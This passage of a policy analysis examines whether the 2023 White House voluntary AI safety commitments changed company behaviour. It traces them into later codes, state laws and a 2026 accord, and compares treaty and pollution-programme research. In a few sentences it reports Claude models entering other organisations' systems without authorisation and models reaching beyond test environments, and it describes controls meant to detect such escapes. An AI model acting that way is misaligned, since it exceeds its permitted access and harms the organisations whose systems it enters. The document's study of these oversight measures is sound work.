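The order and the pledge complemented each other. In this interim period, the order required companies to report the tests they had run, but not to run any. The pledge contained the promise to test, but had not required companies to show the government their results.

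The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the binding requirement after less than 15 months, but the voluntary promises remained. Nicol Turner Lee had warned in the Brookings collection that the order needed backing from Congress to protect it from partisanship.

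The G7 governments published their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day as the order. The code describes itself as an extension of the OECD's AI principles and doesn't mention the White House commitments, but some of its passages are nearly identical to theirs. Both texts warn that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development and add that hacking abilities might have "useful defensive applications". Both also propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses.

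Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen these phrases independently. The White House had also said in July 2023 that it wanted the commitments to support Japan's leadership of the G7 process that produced the code. This is probably the best evidence for Kellogg's claim about governments abroad. But the code is voluntary too, so the borrowed wording still doesn't bind companies. Unlike the White House commitments, the code has a system for companies to publish regular reports on how they apply it, which the OECD opened in February 2025.

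The British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, acknowledged that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones. They reuse even more of the 2023 text than the G7 code does. One paragraph lists eight practices in the same order as the White House's eight, mostly in the same words. For example, companies again promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights.

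The Seoul text describes these eight items as "current best practices". Ten months earlier, a White House official had said that some of them would change the status quo. Either companies had changed quickly or, more likely for the leading developers, the items were already best practice in 2023.

The main new promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework that included the level of risk at which a company would stop developing a model. Companies acted on this promise more visibly than on the other Seoul commitments, but the idea did not come from the 2023 White House text. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google had followed before the summit.

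### From promises to state law

California State Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047, his 2024 bill on the safety of very large models, by saying that it asked developers to test for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Their report came out in June 2025. One of its lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who had questioned in 2024 whether companies would have taken the same steps without the White House pledges.

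Wiener drew on that report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost them up to $1 million.

In the law's findings, the legislature cited existing company practice, not the White House commitments. It found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A poorly kept promise can help a law's supporters because it shows that companies accept a practice but don't reliably follow it. The late and missing safety reports of early 2025 were examples they could use.

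SB 53 resembles the 2023 text in places. It covers the security of "unreleased model weights", a phrase from the third commitment, and its public reports overlap with the sixth. But the Seoul commitments and several companies' own frameworks already covered these subjects, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the drafters worked from the White House text.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, partly because it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. The company argued that without the law, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. On this view, the law matters mostly because it stops companies from dropping practices that they could drop under a voluntary pledge at the risk of criticism alone.

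New York's RAISE Act resembles the 2023 White House commitments mostly because it follows California's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and said it built on that framework, which lawmakers had agreed to follow closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

These cases offer little support for the fear that the pledges delayed legislation. The Biden administration issued a binding order three months after the first companies signed, and Wiener used the companies' promises to argue for a law. Congress passed no comparable law, but it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction can be explained without the pledges. There is no well-documented case of a legislator or official dropping a proposal because the commitments seemed to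 make it unnecessary, which would be better evidence of delay.

### The pledges after January 2025

The commitments stayed in place when President Trump revoked the executive order, because they were the companies' own promises. No signatory has publicly withdrawn.

Anthropic briefly appeared to have dropped the commitments. On 5 March 2025, TechCrunch correctly reported that the company had removed them from its online transparency hub. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had first noticed the change. But Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to the pledges and that the hub still reflected its progress on them. It said it would add a section showing where its work matched them, to avoid confusion. Its page on voluntary commitments now lists them again.

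The pledges were to last only until similar regulation arrived. SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now cover much of the same ground, so a signatory could argue that some of the pledges have expired. No company seems to have made this argument in public, and it would not apply to every pledge. For instance, SB 53 doesn't require companies to pay outsiders for finding flaws or to build AI that helps with climate change.

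### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed new voluntary promises with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects part of the text to recent incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

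Sources disagree about the document's title. Mascellino and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They all mean the same document, so one phrase may be its title and the other a heading. The first is the safer choice because the White House has since referred to "the Accord".

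The signatories agreed to four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
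2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

This arrangement borrows very little from the 2023 text. It looks more like how large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Meta has experience with a similar arrangement for privacy, because its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent board committee and an outside assessor.

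That experience may have influenced the accord, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources confirmed his role but said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials had helped shape the text. Leading companies gave the White House input on the 2023 commitments, but this time one of them wrote the draft, which makes it even more likely that the promises suit the companies that signed.

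The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
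| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates are an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of following up on most of the promises. But there are still no penalties, and the companies only have to hire their auditors by the end of December. As Stan points out, no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Under the four steps, the auditors' findings go to a board committee and don't have to be published, so outsiders may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

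### What is new for each signatory

Some of the accord's measures were ones that the companies were already taking in some form or had already promised, as the Associated Press observed in a story carried by NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It did not go through them company by company. Public documents suggest roughly the following:

| Company | Made the 2023 commitments? | Closest earlier step | What the accord probably adds |
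|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Promised in 2024 a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own safety policy | A deadline, and a wider audit |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Made its safety committee an independent board committee in 2024 | An outside auditor for its controls |
| Google | July 2023 | Published a safety framework and used outside testers | An outside auditor and a designated board committee |
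| Meta | July 2023 | Published a safety framework | An outside auditor and a designated board committee |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Published a method for assessing risks | Probably most of the last three steps |
| xAI | No | Published a risk framework and agreed to government testing | An outside auditor and a designated board committee |

The first step adds the least, since all six had already described how they assess dangerous abilities, but its clause on unintended access is newer. In 2023, companies promised to test whether a model could help someone hack. The accord also covers models that break into systems on their own during tests, which had become a practical problem by 2026.

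Four of the companies had made related promises under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Companies that sign that chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks and for checking that their safety measures are adequate. Meta, which wrote the first draft of the accord, refused to sign the code, so on paper the accord adds more to Meta's commitments than to those of the other large developers.

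The outside audit is the most substantial addition for nearly all the companies. They have used outside testers for years, but mostly to examine models. An auditor under the accord is supposed to examine the company's controls, for instance by checking whether an alarm goes off when a model in training tries to reach the internet. But the phrase "auditor or evaluator" is loose, so a company might try to count a testing firm it already uses. Similarly, a company that must "designate" a board committee could give the job to its existing audit committee.

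The accord has also revived the argument about voluntary promises and law. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which is weaker than the Biden administration's description of the 2023 commitments as a bridge to government action. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were done. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

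The worry about delay is more plausible here than it was in 2023. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and on the day it was signed, Trump promised not to limit AI's development. But Congress was already at an impasse, so the accord may be filling a gap that would have existed anyway.

Comparing the accord's six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon may help show what the accord changes. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but didn't sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to it. If the six signatories have outside auditors for their controls in early 2027 and these two companies don't, that would be fairly good evidence that the accord had an effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the day after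 the auditor deadline and may explain some changes to companies' internal controls, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

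## What the met and unmet pledges show

Scores on the eight pledges ranged from 92% for watermarks to 17% for the security of model weights. The evidence doesn't show that the White House succeeded with watermarks or that it failed with security. The pledges with the highest scores are not always the ones that seem to have changed what companies did.

### The eight pledges compared

The scores below come from Wang and colleagues. The entries for cost, benefit and visibility are rough judgements about a large developer.

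| Pledge | Practice before July 2023 | Cost to the company | Commercial benefit | Visible to outsiders? | Score | Evidence that the pledge caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and labels | Standard in place, plans announced | Moderate | Some | Yes | 92% | Fairly good for Amazon |
| Public reports | Common among leaders | Low, but can delay a launch | Some | Yes | 64% | Very weak |
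| Research on societal risks | Common | Low, because the pledge is vague | Some | Partly | 55% | Weak (Meta's security tests) |
| Information sharing | Older forums, little confidential sharing | Low to join, higher to share | Some | Membership only | 53% | Mostly timing (the Frontier Model Forum) |
| Red-teaming | Common among leaders, on fewer risks | Moderate to high | High | Hardly | 35% | Weak (Microsoft's extra staff) |
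| Society's great challenges | Common | Low | High | Yes | 35% | None found |
| Bug bounties | Two AI programmes, many for ordinary software | Low | Some | Yes | 34% | Fairly good for Google |
| Weight security | Mostly unknown | High | High | Hardly | 17% | Very weak |

Bug bounties have the second-lowest score, but Google's bounty is one of the two best-documented effects of the commitments. Both effects occurred at a single company, and a change at one company has little effect on an average across 16 companies.

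In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review found the pledges on societal research and on society's great challenges easy for companies to meet. Yet Wang and colleagues scored the companies at 35% on the great challenges pledge, partly because none of the 16 met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI. The companies earned about 53% of the points on the other two criteria. Wang and colleagues also gave no credit for ordinary business, so Amazon got no point for selling computing services to companies that use AI to develop drugs and save energy.

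Four explanations could account for the pattern of scores. Eight pledges are too few for a statistical test, and companies were often already keeping the pledges that were easy to keep. Still, each explanation fits some pledges much better than others.

### Promises the companies were already keeping

Much of the record on public reports, watermarks and societal research reflects what companies were already doing before they signed. Four of the first seven signatories had published long safety reports in the months before they signed, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found a labelling standard in 2021. A page from 2019 earned Salesforce a point for protecting children.

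Existing practice also explains differences between companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk on the White House's list, and an outside group had tested both companies' models for self-replication before the signing. Amazon and Meta were behind the other leading developers three months after signing and still behind at the end of 2024.

The red-teaming scores fit this explanation, even though the average is only 35% and most of the first seven companies were already red-teaming before July 2023. Those seven earned 12 of their 21 possible points (57%). The low average comes largely from the nine later signatories, which had less testing in place to begin with and earned 5 of 27 (19%).

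Amazon is a better counterexample. It came last in Stanford's first transparency index and, before it signed, had no public plan for watermarks. Its later technical report and watermarks were a change from its earlier practice, whether the pledge or competition prompted them.

### Cheap and profitable promises

Cost explains little about which pledges scored well, but it explains a good deal about which parts of a pledge companies carried out:

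| Pledge | Easier part | Companies that met it | Harder part | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Join a forum | 16 of 16 | Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Public reports | Describe what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Report safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| Red-teaming | Use outside testers | 8 of 16 | Test for every listed risk | 2 of 16 |

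In each of these pledges, the companies mostly did the part that took little effort or risk, or that helped them sell something. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, but to report safety evaluations, a company has to run them first and may then have to publish embarrassing results.

Bug bounties are the main exception. Anthropic's top reward for jailbreaks in 2024 was $15,000, a trivial sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Yet eight signatories scored zero on bounties, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, which could all easily have afforded one.

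The pledge to secure model weights also doesn't support the idea that companies kept the promises that were profitable. Companies that sell access to a model with secret weights have a strong financial interest in keeping them secret, so by that reasoning this pledge should have been one of the best kept. It may well have been, but companies published too little about their security for anyone to tell.

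### Visible promises

A company with eight promises to keep and limited time might start with the ones outsiders can check. The scores seem to support this. Watermarks score highest and public reports second highest, and outsiders can see both. Weight security, which outsiders can barely see, scores lowest. Meta's spokesperson confirmed in 2024 that the company did not test for self-replication, which outsiders would otherwise have had trouble establishing.

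However, Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, so the more visible pledges would score higher even if the companies had worked equally hard on all eight.

Companies also did badly on two visible promises. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although they would surely have publicised such work. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the model, so visibility may have helped outsiders get the report, but not on time.

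### Disclosure and automatic passes

Some of the pattern comes from how the researchers had to score the companies. The automatic passes on watermarks raised the top score, but it would still have been the highest without them, at about 84%.

Disclosure matters more for the lowest-scoring pledges. The 17% for weight security mostly measures what companies disclosed about their security, and they had a plausible reason to disclose little.

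The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues scored each criterion yes or no, and awarded the point for helpful steps even where a company did other things that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

This explanation works poorly for public reports. The sixth pledge was a promise to publish, so a company that had published no safety evaluations of a covered model had not kept it. The explanation also works poorly for bug bounties, since an unpublicized bounty attracts few submissions.

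Existing practice therefore best explains which companies did well, and cost best explains which parts of a pledge they neglected. The scores for weight security mainly reflect disclosure. None of the four explanations accounts well for the bug bounty scores. All of the first seven signatories earned at least one point, but only Adobe did among the other nine. IBM and Salesforce sell software that attackers would want to break into, though the later companies may have thought bounties were for consumer products.

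### What high compliance can mean

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar problem with treaties. Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties have strong penalties. Some scholars concluded that penalties were unnecessary, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries may be signing treaties that require little of them.

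They illustrated the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board cuts its music budget, and an orchestra loses three-quarters of its rehearsals. A board member goes to 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, and she can't tell that from the number of mistakes.

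Downs and colleagues called the missing quantity the depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested roughly estimating what countries would have done either from the situation on the day of signing or by projecting the earlier trend forward.

They then used a model of two countries that cut tariffs to show why deep agreements need penalties. A simplified version of the condition for a treaty to hold is:

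G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

G is what a country gains by cheating once, L is what it loses in each period of punishment, n is the number of those periods, and d is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then count for about 1.85 times L, and punishment that never ends counts for 19 times L.

As a treaty requires more, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of co-operating. In the paper's example, both countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut them by 5% holds if cheating is punished for two periods. No cut larger than about 37% can hold, even if the punishment lasts for ever.

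The White House commitments had no formal penalty, so a company that broke one risked mostly bad publicity. If companies weighed that risk against the burden of keeping each promise, they would keep the easy promises and neglect those that were a greater burden than the criticism. They roughly did this with the easier and harder parts of each pledge. Google's late model card also fits this theory, since Google gained something by launching in March 2025 before publishing the card and risked only complaints.

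The theory fits less well here because Downs and colleagues set out to explain high compliance, and the signatories met only about half of the 30 criteria. That could mean the commitments required more than the companies wanted to do, or just that the companies published too little, so a low score is no better than a high one as a measure of how much a pledge required.

The treaty scholars whom critics call the "managerial" school would read the same record differently. They argue that countries break treaties mainly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply or circumstances change, and seldom out of defiance. The record partly supports this view, since the companies and their critics disagreed about what "frontier" and "public release" meant, and competition was much fiercer in 2025 than in 2023. But the ambiguity usually favoured the companies, which had helped to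 shape the text and had no reason to insist on clearer wording.

### Whether signing changes the signatory

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, took up the related problem that countries choose whether to sign. She compared it to a drug trial in which sick and healthy people decide for themselves whether to take the medicine. The sick will take it and the healthy won't, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards tells doctors nothing about the drug.

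Her case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current international transactions. She used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that signed did impose fewer restrictions. But the big change came about four years before they signed, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF also encouraged countries to sign once it thought they were ready.

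von Stein then used a statistical model to allow for reasons for signing that nobody can observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the treaty had little power to constrain countries beyond the conditions that had led them to sign. Mostly, it screened them.

The White House commitments look similar to treaties in some ways. Officials chose which companies to approach, and leading developers gave input on the text and were already doing much of what they promised. If anything, selection may be a bigger problem here, because the commitments were easier to make and so are weaker evidence that a signer intended to keep them. Governments usually have to win domestic support before they ratify a treaty, while a company could sign the commitments with only its chief executive's approval.

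*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005), a reply in the same issue, argues that an agreement can both screen and constrain. A government that plans to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it will try harder to comply when that becomes difficult because its reputation is at stake. Evidence of screening therefore doesn't rule out an effect of signing.

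Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's numbers. An earlier study by Simmons had found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's model roughly halved that estimate. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the difference to how the two studies allowed for the passage of time. They then matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and again found an effect close to the original one.

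In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins argue that if a country changes its behaviour because it expects to sign a treaty, the change is an effect of the treaty even if it happens before signing. The same could be true of a company that promised watermarks in May 2023 after hearing from the White House in April. If so, counting everything companies did before 21 July as existing practice would understate what the commitments achieved.

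This argument can apply only to work done in the few months before the pledges, though. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and co-founded the labelling standard in 2021, before anyone had proposed the pledges, so it can't have been preparing for them.

Signing can also help make a practice last or spread. The best test of whether the pledges made practices last came in 2025, when competition gave companies a reason to skip safety reports. Google published late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, so the pledges did little, if anything, to sustain the practice. There is stronger evidence that the practices spread. Governments copied much of the 2023 text into the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, and companies that had never dealt with the White House then signed at Seoul. A comparison of signatories' scores would not capture this spread.

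### What pollution programmes found

Economists have better data on voluntary programmes to cut pollution, because American law requires many factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they join. The results should make us cautious about voluntary promises, though they are mixed.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Only a small share of the invited companies joined, but they accounted for a large share of the pollution, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

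The targets measured cuts from 1988 levels, three years before the programme began. A factory that released 100 tonnes in 1988 and 75 tonnes in 1991 would already have been halfway to the 50% target when it joined. If it had instead stayed out and kept cutting by the same number of tonnes each year, it would have released about 42 tonnes in 1995 and still beaten the target. Wang and colleagues' search for company actions "since the beginning of 2023" has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes the months before the companies made their commitments.

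*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied firms in the American chemical industry and accounted for firms having chosen whether to join. It found that participants cut their releases more than other firms did, but by less than the programme's goals. Firms joined largely for public recognition and to avoid the costs of liability and stricter regulation. The AI companies had much the same motives in 2023.

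In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) disagreed with the earlier study by Madhu Khanna. They looked at invited manufacturers in 19 industry groups and found that emissions fell between 1991 and 1995 because of a separate trend, not the programme. They also found that 33/50 may have attracted some of the worst polluters, so the companies that join a voluntary programme are not always the ones already doing well.

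Using more detailed data, Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants did cut their releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when the researchers recorded only whether the parent company had joined. A company can join and then change its practices at only some sites, which a company-wide average partly hides.

Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association, did worse. The association required members to follow environmental and safety principles but did not at first punish those that failed to. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the mandatory toxics reports from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry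 has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Climate Challenge is the closest of the three to the AI commitments in form. American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and largely chose their own measures. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) examines the programme's results from 1995 to 2000. Overall, participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities. But early joiners, which had been under more political pressure, cut theirs more than late joiners, many of which apparently got credit for belonging without doing much.

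Reviews of these programmes reached similar conclusions. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that the results were disappointing and seemed related to weak goals. Darnall added that companies outside a programme might even have set themselves stronger goals than the programme did. A review of case studies, published in the magazine Resources (2007), found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements and concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend where governments want companies to change a lot.

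### How far this applies to 16 AI companies

The methods used in these studies mostly can't be applied to the AI commitments. Economists could compare many factories that reported the same chemicals in the same units, before and after a programme began. Only 16 companies signed the AI commitments, and there is no agreed unit for measuring red-teaming. No law required AI companies to report their practices in 2022, so there are no figures for the years before the commitments.

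The data on AI companies also come from the companies themselves. When Vidovic and Khanna (2011) retested 33/50 at the level of individual facilities, they used mandatory reports because earlier research had found a strategic bias in companies' voluntary disclosures about their greenhouse gas reductions. A score based on AI companies' own announcements could have the same bias. It would probably make companies with good public relations look better than they are, and might make secretive ones look worse.

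The AI companies that signed in July 2023 scored far higher than those that signed in September, but the low September scores are not evidence that those companies signed for show. Most of them were not trying to build frontier models, and some of the pledges hardly applied to them. The distinction between early and late joiners is therefore harder to apply here than to the utilities, which were all in the same business.

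The dispute over 33/50 shows that even with good data, a general improvement across an industry can look like the effect of a programme. AI companies were also improving in ways that had little to do with the commitments, and AI21 Labs became much more open without signing them. The threat of regulation makes it harder still to compare companies inside a programme with those outside it, because it can push both to improve.

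The finding about facilities has a parallel in the AI commitments. Amazon's watermark changed one product, and Google's bounty changed one programme. If the commitments worked mainly through small, specific changes like these, researchers will find more effects by looking at individual products than by comparing companies' total scores.

Voluntary environmental programmes without penalties have usually had small effects or none that researchers could find, though effects were larger among some participants. It is reasonable to start by expecting the same of the AI commitments, and the scattered evidence on them is consistent with that.

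### Designing the next set of pledges

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that want promises from AI companies. The first is to write precise pledges that state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The White House wanted a short text that the public could read, but it could have put the details in an appendix.

The second is to ask different things of different companies. Wang and colleagues point to the pledges on sexual images made without consent, which the White House announced in September 2024. Under those pledges, Meta and Microsoft have different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

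Their third recommendation is that the public should be able to check what companies did, which is the purpose of the six-month report they propose. For the first seven signatories, this report would have been due in January 2024. The most useful version would cover changes, not just compliance. For Amazon's watermarks, it might have looked like this:

| Question for the company | What was publicly known about Amazon by January 2024 |
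|---|---|
| What did you do before you signed? | No known watermark on AI images |
| What have you changed since? | Titan images carry a watermark by default |
| When did you decide to do this? | Not disclosed |
| What other reasons did you have? | Not disclosed, though rivals were already marking images |
| What is still to come? | A public tool to detect the watermark |

Amazon never gave the two answers that would help most in judging whether the pledge mattered. If it approved the watermark before the White House began asking companies about watermarks in April 2023, the pledge can't have been the reason. A decision in June would be harder to interpret, because Amazon might already have expected to sign. If it decided in August, the case that the pledge mattered would be much stronger.

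Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate in such a report. A government could reduce this by asking each company to describe its current practices before it signs, and by having an auditor check both documents. A company might then understate its starting point to make its progress look larger, but most would hesitate to tell the government in writing that they did not test their models when they did.

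The environmental programmes suggest two further rules. Progress should count from the day of signing, so that companies don't get credit for earlier work. Governments should also collect the same information from companies that don't sign, as they did from factories through the mandatory toxics reports. That requires a law, which would be difficult for a government that chose voluntary pledges because it couldn't pass one.

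More precise pledges won't necessarily change what companies do any more than vague ones. The 33/50 targets were exact, but companies could still meet them partly with cuts they had already made. Downs and colleagues would also expect companies to resist precise promises that demand a lot of them, unless breaking those promises had consequences. A government may have to choose between a vague pledge that everyone signs and a demanding one that only a few companies accept.

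The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 must say by 31 December how and when they will introduce technical controls on their models. They could improve on the 2023 commitments by also listing the controls they already had on the day they signed. That list would give outsiders a baseline of the kind nobody recorded in July 2023.
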